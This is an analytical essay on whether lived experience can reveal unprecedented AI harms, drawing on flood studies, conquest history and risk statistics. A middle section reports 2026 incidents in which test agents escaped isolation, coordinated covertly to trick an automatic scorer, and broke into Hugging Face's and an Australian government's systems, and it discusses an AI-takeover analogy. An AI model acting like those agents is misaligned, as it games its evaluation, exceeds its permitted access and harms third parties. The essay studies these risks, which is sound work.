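# Lived experience as a guide to AI harms that have never happened

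## The argument and the terms it uses

Participatory harm identification means finding a technology's possible harms by asking the people it affects. AI researchers do this through interviews, workshops, surveys and complaints channels. One objection to the practice concerns what affected people can know. They can report what has happened to them, but some of the harms that most worry AI researchers have never happened to anyone, such as humans losing control of AI systems or an AI system helping someone to kill on a mass scale.

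Until early 2023, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare in London, 20% at first and later 25%. It then brought in dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently, and stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, met 15 drivers a few months after the change. Many of them already doubted that Uber was keeping to 25%. One driver who got £32 for a trip had asked the passenger, who had paid £64. The researchers then analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers and found that Uber's median cut had risen to 29%, and that the company took more than half the fare on some trips. The mean cut had stayed at 25%, so the drivers' complaint and the company's claim of a stable average could both be right.

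The same driver's eight years of trips have no obvious bearing on whether a future AI system could escape its operators' control. The driver may have a view on this, even a good one, but it will presumably come from reading, conversation or reasoning, as anyone else's would.

### Terms

Lived experience is knowledge a person gains by living through events rather than reading or hearing about them. The phrase translates the German *Erlebnis*, a term used by the philosophers Wilhelm Dilthey and Edmund Husserl. Another German word, *Erfahrung*, refers to knowledge that comes from practice or repetition. Drivers have plenty of this too, such as a sense of which trips pay and at what hour. *Erfahrung* is close to the usual meaning of experience-based expertise, which is skill or knowledge gained through practice and without formal qualifications.

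Such knowledge can go out of date even for someone who stays in the same job. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from past trips, and treated the models' accuracy as an upper limit on what drivers could work out for themselves. A model trained on 2021 trips accounted for about 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. In 2023, when dynamic pricing arrived, a model trained on the previous year's trips did worse than guessing the average would have. By 2024, the previous year's trips predicted pay well again. Other things also changed in 2023, so dynamic pricing may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy.

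Community knowledge is what people facing similar conditions learn by pooling and discussing their experience. No single driver could have established that Uber took its largest cuts from the most expensive fares. That required many people's records and researchers who could combine them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) makes the general point that people may be able to realise something is harming them without technical or legal knowledge, but they often need such knowledge to make their case.

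A hazard is a source of possible harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from international standards, with high voltage and disease-causing agents as examples. An AI system with a dangerous ability is also a hazard. In this report, harm means damage that someone has suffered.

Some researchers define harm in terms of experience. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, define harms from algorithmic systems as "the adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation". Taken literally, this excludes every harm that nobody has yet lived through, but that is a weak basis for the objection. Shelby and colleagues wrote their taxonomy to help practitioners anticipate potential harms, so they plainly think people can reason about a harm before anyone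 suffers it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, repeat the definition but still discuss the risk of harm, and describe rogue AI as a public worry about something yet to be observed. The definition is about how to use the word "harm", so it doesn't settle who can foresee which harms.

A pathway is the chain of steps from a hazard to a harm, and a safeguard is a technical measure, rule or organisation meant to break the chain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws pathways as causal maps and cautions that each map covers only one of the plausible scenarios.

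Weapons uplift is help from an AI system that makes someone more able to build or use a weapon. One pathway might run from a chatbot's advice to an order for genetic material, then to laboratory work and the release of a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks for policymakers, lists screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences as a safeguard at the second step. "Uplift" can also refer to a randomised trial of how much AI adds to what people can do.

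Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It records wide disagreement among experts, some of whom think such scenarios are implausible while others think they could end in human extinction. The term is used more loosely elsewhere, and on the loosest reading it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date". The same work describes a three-level scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The lowest level, "deviation", does some harm but falls short of national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is hard, but still possible, to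 contain. "Strict" loss of control, the highest level, is permanent and as severe as possible.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms the objection can be put as an argument:

1. What a community distinctively adds to the search for AI harms is knowledge from harms its members have suffered.
2. No one has suffered a catastrophic loss of control of AI systems, or a mass-casualty attack made possible by AI.
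3. Experience of one harm supports no conclusion about a harm of another kind or scale.
4. So what communities distinctively add gives little information about these risks.

This is a reconstruction. No author seems to give all four steps together, though several come near to one or another of them.

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the argument's conclusion. Fröhling and colleagues write that the methods researchers use to think ahead about new technology, including workshops with laypeople, are typically "anchored in concrete use contexts and near-term horizons". This limits what the methods can reveal about distant or system-wide consequences. But they say the same of expert panels, and their explanation does not depend on who has suffered which harms. Part of it is psychological: people undervalue distant outcomes,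 overlook failures that cascade and play down rare events.

They also asked 42 experts and 42 laypeople to trace the consequences of four AI products by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The products ranged from companion chatbots already in wide use to a purely conceptual "death app". Compared with simulated AI participants, the experts named fewer risks, and these were generally less systemic, though judges thought them more likely. The laypeople's risks were more emotionally charged and also less systemic. Any doubt this casts on asking the public about far-off risks also applies to asking specialists. None of the four products, however, was a weapon or an AI system out of control.

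Some people who favour participation support the first premise. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, urge expert panels and advisory boards to recognise the lived experience of AI harm as "a form of evidence that technically-oriented research will not reveal". A critic can agree and still ask what that experience is evidence of. The premise is less secure as a description of what participatory methods do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends ways for the public to report perceived harms as well as observed ones. *Particip-AI* (2024) sets out a method for asking lay users about the harms and benefits of AI applications that do not exist yet, including the harms of not developing them. *ECHO* (2025) also involves laypeople in anticipating harm, because they may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. These methods do collect forecasts,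 but the question that matters for premise 1 is whether those forecasts draw on the forecaster's own experience.

Premise 2 holds as long as it includes the word "catastrophic". Someone may well have lived through a deviation in Apollo's sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separately discusses a "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control wears away. A person could at least notice that slow process while living through it. How much room such cases leave for lived experience depends on whether the feared harm is new in kind, in mechanism or only in scale.

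Ziosi and colleagues make a claim very like premise 3, but about databases of AI incidents. They write that past incidents "will necessarily not be reflective of future incidents that have yet to occur", and compare this to past performance in financial markets. The comparison supports a weaker claim than premise 3. A share's history may be a poor guide to its future without being worthless, and they themselves call the databases a useful reference for what could happen. Perhaps more tellingly, they expect developers' safety teams, database maintainers, security experts, foresight researchers, intergovernmental bodies and regulators to identify events with no historical precedent. Users and other affected people appear on a neighbouring list, for anticipating consequences that emerge once AI systems are in use.

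The survey by Bo and colleagues suggests a similar habit of mind. They asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics to rate methods for studying four risks, and some of the methods involved research with people. Researchers with a social-science bent preferred those methods by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, but the preference shrank by 0.33 points for risks still in the future. For human extinction, one of the four risks, the methods involving people were expert testing to make a system fail and interviews with teams that had deployed powerful AI systems, neither of which would have reached the driver. The survey measured what researchers find useful, and they could be wrong.

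The conclusion more or less follows from the premises, though this depends a good deal on the word "distinctively". If the argument is right, a driver can still read about AI risk and think it through, but being a driver adds nothing. Premise 2 is as true of engineers as of drivers, so the argument counts against communities in particular only if engineers have something besides experience of harm to go on, such as theory or experiments.

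Standpoint theorists reject premise 1 because they define a standpoint as a critical understanding of one's social position, which takes work to reach and so is more than experience. A second reply disputes premise 3. A driver who has never encountered a rogue AI may know exactly how a company comes to ignore its complaints line, and a safeguard against an entirely new hazard may depend on a complaints line. The driver knows about an institutional weak point, a place where an organisation responsible for a safeguard is likely to fail. Such knowledge can be relevant to a future harm even if it reveals nothing about what that harm would be like.

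### A strong conclusion and a weak one

"Little" in step 4 is vague, so people can agree to it while meaning different things. The strong conclusion is that the experience of affected people reveals nothing about unprecedented harms. The weak conclusion is that their experience is not enough to find or judge such harms. The phrase "no conclusion" in premise 3 leads to the strong version. If the phrase were "only uncertain conclusions", the premise would support only the weak version.

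Few people have reason to reject the weak conclusion. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which gathers reports of experience from what Reddit users write about AI, comes close to it. The study found grief at the loss of a discontinued AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy its authors reviewed. Harms to society as a whole, such as the concentration of power, rarely came up, and people often had trouble linking them to a particular AI system. The study concludes that expert lists and reports from experience are both essential.

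If the strong conclusion is right, a team looking for ways that control of an AI system might fail loses nothing by leaving out affected people, whereas if only the weak one is right, the team should listen to them and also do a great deal of other work. A single good case of experience exposing a step towards an unprecedented harm would refute the strong conclusion, but any number of such cases could be consistent with the weak one. Evidence that people seldom mention catastrophic risks is poor support for the strong conclusion, because they may know things that bear on those risks without making the connection.

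### Knowledge and the right to take part

This argument concerns what people can know, which is separate from whether they have a right to be heard. Advocates of participation often give both reasons together. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI development, lists them separately. One is that technical documents may not capture the local knowledge and lived experience of affected communities. The other is the democratic principle that people affected by AI systems should have a voice in their development and oversight. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* makes a similar distinction between knowledge that designers may lack and participation as a moral imperative.

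Some standards for participation cover only whether people get a say, not whether they help identify risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades public participation in tiers, and the top tier requires public consultation, responses to comments, risk communication and efforts to build public understanding. A consultation could meet all of these conditions without uncovering any risk that experts had missed, which is not a defect if its purpose is to give people a say.

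People who live below a planned dam have a claim to be consulted even if none of them can calculate the load on its wall, but their claim is not evidence that the wall will hold. Likewise, the four-step argument could be sound without affecting the right to take part, so nobody can answer the argument by appealing to that right.

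## What it means to say a harm has never happened

As of December 2026, premise 2 appears to be true, since neither of the feared AI catastrophes has happened to anyone. But a harm can be unprecedented in its scale, its mechanism or its kind, and the premise could mean any of these. Someone who has lived through a small version of a disaster presumably knows more about the large version than someone who has lived through nothing like it.

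### Scale, mechanism and kind

Suppose a town's river has risen two metres above its banks several times in living memory, always after heavy rain. A four-metre flood would be new in scale. If a dam upstream broke in dry weather and flooded the town, the harm would be familiar but the mechanism would be new. Residents who remember earlier floods would still know which streets fill first, but watching the weather would not warn them.

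Novelty of kind means that nothing similar is on record, and clear examples are hard to find. X-ray tubes began to injure the people who worked with them in 1896, within months of Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of the rays. The workers felt nothing at the time and the burns appeared later, as with sunburn, so the harm was not clearly new in kind.

Whether an event is new in kind depends on how finely one describes it. Someone defending premise 2 could describe an AI takeover in so much detail that nothing in history resembles it, but the same method would make tomorrow's bus crash unprecedented. Someone attacking the premise could call a takeover "losing out to something stronger", which has happened to almost everybody. A more useful test is whether the resemblance to a past event supports any conclusion about the new one. An X-ray worker in 1896 could have learned from sunburn that an injury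 may appear hours after the exposure that caused it, but he would not have learned from it to expect the cancers.

### Unimagined and unobserved harms

Some harms have never happened because nobody has thought of them, while others are familiar from scenarios and warnings. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into a model of AI risk. People have clearly imagined loss of control and weapons uplift. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Companies screen orders for synthetic DNA because somebody imagined a customer who wanted to make a pathogen.

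If nobody has imagined a harm, no researcher can ask a community about it, and experts are no better placed than anyone else. Once someone has imagined a scenario, people can break it into steps and ask whether anyone has lived through something like each one. The whole pathway may never have been observed even though several of its steps, such as an organisation missing an alarm or leaving an email unread, already happen every week without AI.

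A harm that people have imagined can still happen in a way that nobody imagined. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an AI system had broken into its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes this as a match for the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. But the company did not yet know where the attack had come from, and the source turned out to be odder than the industry had forecast.

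### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents it had meant to keep offline and apart from one another reached the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model did most of this.

Two organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason the agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to find out how the automatic scorer worked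 so that they could trick it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would fail them for cheating. According to OpenAI, this belief was wrong and the effort did not improve their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical account as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into the account of someone who used another service. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but on 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached data belonging to customers or partners. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists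 and reported the break-in to the police. On this evidence the harm was real but limited, though the evidence comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face themselves, because METR and Redwood did not examine how far the intrusion went.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". It falls short of the definition of loss of control because people could still stop the agents. OpenAI's staff began to stop the test runs when they noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company later quarantined the model responsible. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had got into Hugging Face. The ability to stop agents is of little use while nobody knows what they are doing. The incident would count as a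 "deviation" on Apollo Research's scale, and it is a good example of a precursor, a smaller event that shares part of its mechanism with a feared larger one.

Hugging Face staff now have lived experience of that precursor, including a problem they had not expected. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety guardrails could not distinguish a defender examining malicious code from an attacker writing it, so they blocked the requests. The staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own machines. Anyone planning for a much larger attack by AI agents would want to know about this problem.

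The victims knew first-hand the damage and the difficulties of responding to it, but they couldn't learn from that experience who had attacked them or why. In their disclosure, they said they did not know which model was behind the agents. The next day, Forlini writes, OpenAI contacted them as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. After studying the attack closely, Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reports. That fits what the agents did, but investigators discovered the part involving the scorer only because they could read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI held those records, so the victims depended on the company responsible for the attack to learn its cause.

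An earlier, smaller incident gave people even less to experience. On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from official emails and text messages. The agent retrieved files that were not public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, described the information as aggregated statistics and the impact as "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Researchers who used the portal had the most reason to notice, because the government closed it and then moved the data elsewhere, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department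 website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August but did not notify the Australian agency responsible for the portal until 10 September. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. News of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

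Everyone with a Medicare card lived through the breach, but they only learned about it from the news. So even when premise 2 is false of some small harm, there may be no one with useful lived experience of it. The staff who found the email have some, but it is mostly experience of how slowly a government can pass on a warning.

Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Ordinary users have also begun to describe agents that ignore their instructions.

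### Weapons uplift, with and without victims

No one had told the agents to attack in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. Weapons uplift, by contrast, involves people who intend harm, and whether it has already hurt anyone depends on the weapon.

AI-assisted cyberattacks have many victims. Officials were predicting this harm in the summer of 2026, but in September Martin wrote that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents.

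*AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a single operator whose AI agents compromised 27 organisations. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) says that Spain's data protection agency has reported the country's first breach of personal data by an AI agent. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. Of these, 177 date from 2026, compared with 80 from all of 2025. The AI system ran the attack on its own in 25 cases and only assisted a person in 197. The tracker warns that it counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from journalists and security firms paying more attention.

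The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So although the mechanism is partly new, the harm is old, and the biggest change is in the number of attacks. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a country would go well beyond anything in these reports, but mainly in scale.

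Most victims also can't see the new part of the mechanism. A woman who finds a strange payment on her card statement has the same experience whether a person or an AI agent stole the number. She can explain how long the bank took to refund her and which bills bounced in the meantime, but she won't know an agent was involved unless an investigator tells her. A survey of people like her would record the harm but miss the agent's role in it.

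There seems to be no documented case of anyone using an AI system's help to injure people with a biological weapon, or to injure large numbers with a chemical one. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026) discusses a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Despite its title, the article describes "attempts" to develop biological weapons and mentions no victims. The Anthropic report also covers people in Yemen who used the company's coding tool in work on long-range missiles. That is also weapons uplift, but for conventional weapons, and Elgan again describes development rather than an attack.

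The closest public case to a chemical one involves a single intended victim. KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that James Gates of Charlotte is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. Even if a court accepts all his claims, the case will concern a kind of crime that long predates AI.

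Chemical and biological attacks have already happened without AI. In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. In 2001 letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. If someone repeated either attack with a chatbot's advice, the new part would come at the start, in how the attacker learned what to do. The passengers, postal workers and hospital staff who lived through the earlier attacks would recognise much of what happened after the release. They would recognise less if the weapon were a pathogen that spread around the world. Nearly every adult has experienced a pandemic, though none that was started deliberately.

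### Conquest as a precedent for loss of control

The closest thing to a full-scale precedent for loss of control may be the experience of conquered and colonised peoples. They have had to live under a stronger power that acted against their intentions and that they could neither correct nor stop. Loss of control is roughly the same situation with AI systems as the stronger power.

Some Indigenous writers have argued that catastrophes other people place in the future have already happened to their own peoples. Grace Dillon, an Anishinaabe literary scholar, writes in her introduction to the anthology *Walking the Clouds* (2012) that the Native apocalypse has already taken place. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte makes a similar point about climate change in *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018). Many people dread that climate change will bring ecosystem collapse, forced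 relocation and cultural disintegration. Whyte points out that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through all of these, and that stories presenting them as horrors still to come leave those peoples out.

Whyte's complaint seems fair against anyone who claims that no human society has ever lost control of its future to something more powerful, though neither Dillon nor Whyte was writing about AI.

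In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the history of conquest for a different purpose, to ask how a small force could seize a large part of the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that these men had better, but not vastly better, technology and strategy than their opponents, and knew little about the places they were invading. He infers that a takeover by an AI system with few resources of its own is less far-fetched than people often suppose. He cautions that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

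The parallel goes beyond a small force beating a big one. Cortés relied on tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. An AI system might likewise draw much of its power from people who expected to gain by helping it. Cortés was also out of his superiors' control. The governor of Cuba tried to cancel his expedition and later sent an army to arrest him, but Cortés defeated the army and recruited its soldiers.

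The conquerors differed greatly from AI systems, though. They were human beings who needed food and sleep, and they wanted gold, labour and converts, which other humans could understand and sometimes bargain over. Their need for labour gave them some reason to keep the people they conquered alive, whereas an AI system might have no use for people at all. In the Americas, the invaders were helped by diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity, although this does not explain Afonso's success around the Indian Ocean. The conquerors also came from outside, and the Aztecs could not examine or restrict Cortés before the conflict started, as companies can with the AI systems they build. Finally, every historical conquest left survivors, and most left other peoples beyond the conqueror's reach, but the worst versions of loss of control would leave neither.

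Kokotajlo's evidence for the analogy comes from books, and any careful reader can assess it. It suggests that loss of control is not wholly new in kind, but it gives the descendants of the conquered no special insight into AI. Nobody alive experienced the fall of the Aztec capital, but many people have lived experience of what colonial rule became, including boarding schools that took Indigenous children from their families and dams that flooded reservation land. If humans lost control of AI systems slowly and went on living under them, these people might understand a good deal about that life that an engineer would not. They would have no such advantage if the loss were quick and killed everyone.

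### How much of the premise survives

Premise 2 still holds for the scale of harm. No one has lived through a catastrophe caused by AI, and the incidents of 2026 were far less severe than that.

Whether the mechanism behind a harm has already occurred depends on the hazard. It has occurred in cyberattacks, where AI systems have helped attackers do real damage and have sometimes run the attack themselves. It has not occurred with biological weapons or mass-casualty chemical weapons. Loss of control is in between. Agents have acted against their developers' intentions, cooperated without permission and broken into other organisations' computers, but no published account of these incidents describes agents that kept going after their developers tried to shut them down. A critic can fairly add that the people with experience of this mechanism are mostly engineers and officials, whom participatory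 methods were not designed to reach.

Few of the harms people fear from AI are new in kind. Theft, poisoning, epidemics and subjection to a stronger power are all old. The exception is humanity as a whole permanently losing control, though the history of conquest resembles part of what people fear.

The fact that these catastrophes have never happened therefore gives little support, on its own, to the four-step argument. The argument has to rest mostly on premise 3, especially the claim that experience of a small harm supports no conclusion about a much larger one.

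## Why past harms are a poor guide to larger ones

Premise 3 is that experience of one harm supports no conclusion about a harm of another kind or scale. Much of the best evidence for it comes from research on floods. Floods of very different sizes hit the same places, so researchers can compare what people learned from one flood with how they fared in a bigger one.

### Prisoners of their experience

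In *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962), the geographer Robert Kates studied how people think about floods. He surveyed householders and business owners on the flood plain in LaFollette, a Tennessee town that had a major flood in 1950, and compared it with five other American towns. He concluded that people on flood plains appear to be "very much prisoners of their experience", a passage Yudkowsky quotes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). They could not conceive of floods that had never occurred, and the floods they had recently been through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought they should worry about.

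Because the limit came from recent floods, it could fall again as time passed. Travis's *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)* highlights a passage about LaFollette business owners who stocked up on sandbags right after a flood. They later got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time Kates's interviewers arrived, they were no longer sure where the bags were.

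Repeated flooding taught people useful precautions. In Aurora, Indiana, where most people on the flood plain were sure that floods would return, they moved goods and furniture to higher levels and fitted pumps and valves. But these precautions only work up to a certain depth, because a larger flood can reach the higher levels too.

A flash flood in North Yorkshire gave researchers another chance to test Kates's idea. On 19 June 2005 the River Rye rose three metres in an hour, and its peak flow was almost three times the next highest in a record going back to 1977. Hopkins and Warburton interviewed 19 residents and analysed 156 questionnaires for *Local perception of infrequent, extreme upland flash flooding* (2014). Before the flood, most interviewees had not believed anything like it could happen. Living through it did not always change their expectations. In five of the nine interviews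 with flooded households, people called the flood a one-off, compared with a quarter of questionnaire respondents. One man remembered a flood in the 1930s that had probably risen slowly. Three years after the flash flood, he still thought any future flood would rise slowly too.

These numbers are small, and the people who returned the questionnaire were not a random sample. Hopkins and Warburton also think calling the flood a one-off was reasonable, since the only other documented river flood of that size there was in 1754. Most earlier studies found that people who had been through a flood were more aware of the risk than people who hadn't. But that experience may not prepare them for a flood much larger or faster than the ones they know.

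Having no experience at all is probably worse. After floods devastated parts of Germany in 2021, some residents said in a survey that they hadn't prepared properly because they couldn't imagine such a flood. Ommer (2024) suggests that this lack of imagination could be linked to never having experienced one.

### When the second disaster is much worse

Kates studied what people expected, whereas Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues studied what happened when a second disaster came, in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (2022). They assembled 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. The events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. For each pair, they scored changes in the event's severity, the number of people and assets exposed, their vulnerability, and the damage.

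Most places had learned something from the first event. Vulnerability fell between the two events in 80% of the pairs, and authorities managed the risk with fewer shortcomings in 71%. In seven pairs, though, the second event was much more severe than the first. Kreibich and colleagues call these second events "unprecedented" because local people had probably never experienced anything that large. Damage rose in six of the seven pairs and fell in none.

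The Swedish city of Malmö had a once-in-24-years storm that caused €6 million in direct damage. A few years later, in 2014, it had rain so heavy that, averaged across the city, it should occur about once in 135 years. That storm overwhelmed the sewers, flooded basements and caused about €66 million in direct damage. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, Cape Town added a dam to its water supply and developed ways to restrict demand. The drought that began in 2015 lasted four years and almost emptied the city's reserves.

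Kreibich and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that levees, sewers and reservoirs prevent most damage up to their design limit but may do very little above it, so a town's experience of smaller events can be misleadingly good. The other is that authorities usually act after a disaster rather than before, partly because people give too much weight to the kinds of event they have experienced.

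Protection can also encourage people to put more at risk. Yudkowsky cites research from the 1970s that found dams and levees made floods less frequent but much more damaging, so that average yearly damage went up. People behind a levee remember more and more dry years while the potential loss grows.

AI safeguards may have similar limits. OpenAI's staff could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face. That experience might not help them much with a later system that could prevent people from stopping it, even if that system behaved like the earlier agents up to that point.

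In two of the 45 pairs, damage fell even though the second event was more severe. Flood damage in Barcelona fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018. Along the Danube in Germany and Austria, it fell from €4 billion in 2002 to €2.32 billion in 2013. In both cases, authorities had reorganised their emergency response, improved their warning systems and spent heavily on protection (about €136 million on structures in Barcelona and €3.6 billion on the Danube). But the second floods were only somewhat worse than the first. Average rainfall in Barcelona was 45 mm rather than 38 mm, and the Danube's peak flow at one gauge was about 30% higher. These cases suggest that people can prepare for a moderately bigger disaster if they have the funding, but they do not show that the same approach would work for a much bigger one.

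Seven pairs is a small sample, and the scores rest on expert judgement. A more severe flood also tends to do more damage whatever people have learned, so higher damage doesn't prove that the earlier experience was useless. Malmö might have suffered more without it. The study is stronger evidence that lessons from a smaller disaster are insufficient than that they are worthless.

### What five quiet years can show

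A community might also point to harms its members have not suffered as evidence that the risk is low. Even if a million people have used AI systems for five years and none has experienced a catastrophe, the strength of this evidence depends on whether the harm strikes people one at a time or all at once.

Suppose a harm has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The probability of getting through all of them without the harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A common way to set an upper bound on *p* is to ask how high it could be before such a clean record had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives:

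*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The result is a 95% upper bound. The true probability could be far lower, even zero, but the clean record alone cannot rule out values up to the bound.

Some harms affect people separately, such as an injury from following a chatbot's medical advice. Each year of each person's experience can then count as a trial, so a million people over five years provide five million trials. If none of them has been injured this way, the upper bound on the risk is about 3 in 5 million per person per year. That is reassuring, and the bound would be ten times lower if ten million people reported no such injuries over the same period.

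Some harms, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, would strike everyone at once. Each year then counts as one trial for everyone, so the million people have all lived through the same five trials, and asking ten million would not add any. With *n* = 5, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45% a year. It would take 299 catastrophe-free years to bring the bound below 1%.

If any single run of an AI agent could start a catastrophe, we can count each run as a trial instead of each year. The yearly bound is still 45% if the number of runs stays the same from year to year. The enormous number of harmless runs so far makes the bound for each run tiny, but there are also an enormous number of runs in a year, and the two effects cancel exactly. If people run more agents next year, the bound for that year is higher.

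The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability stays constant. Independence is doubtful even for harms that affect people separately, because millions of people may use the same AI model. A fault in one update could injure many of them in the same week, so five million person-years may contain much less information than five million independent trials. A constant probability is even more doubtful. We can learn almost nothing about an AI system that might be able to escape human control in 2027 from one that could not have done so in 2022. If the older years don't count, there are fewer than five trials. The probability could also fall if safeguards improve faster than the systems' abilities.

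This is probably the strongest argument for premise 3, because it does not depend on anyone reasoning badly. The same bound would apply to a perfectly rational community with perfect memories, and to engineers with no other evidence.

### Learning about rare events from experience

People may also misjudge rare events they have experienced. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a choice between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read a description of each gamble's outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid. When they felt they knew enough, they chose one button to play for real.

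One problem offered either a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Only 36% of the students who had read the description took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The students who clicked chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight, and those who read the descriptions chose as if they gave them too much.

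Much of the difference came from how little the students sampled. They typically clicked about 15 times per problem, or around seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a big loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students saw it less often than its probability predicted, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with only six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as predicted. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so the greater weight on recent draws adds to the tendency to discount it.

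Researchers have since disagreed about whether small samples are the whole explanation. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even apart from this sampling error. The disagreement hardly matters for premise 3, because even if small samples explain everything, people can reason sensibly from their experience and still miss a disaster that their experience doesn't include.

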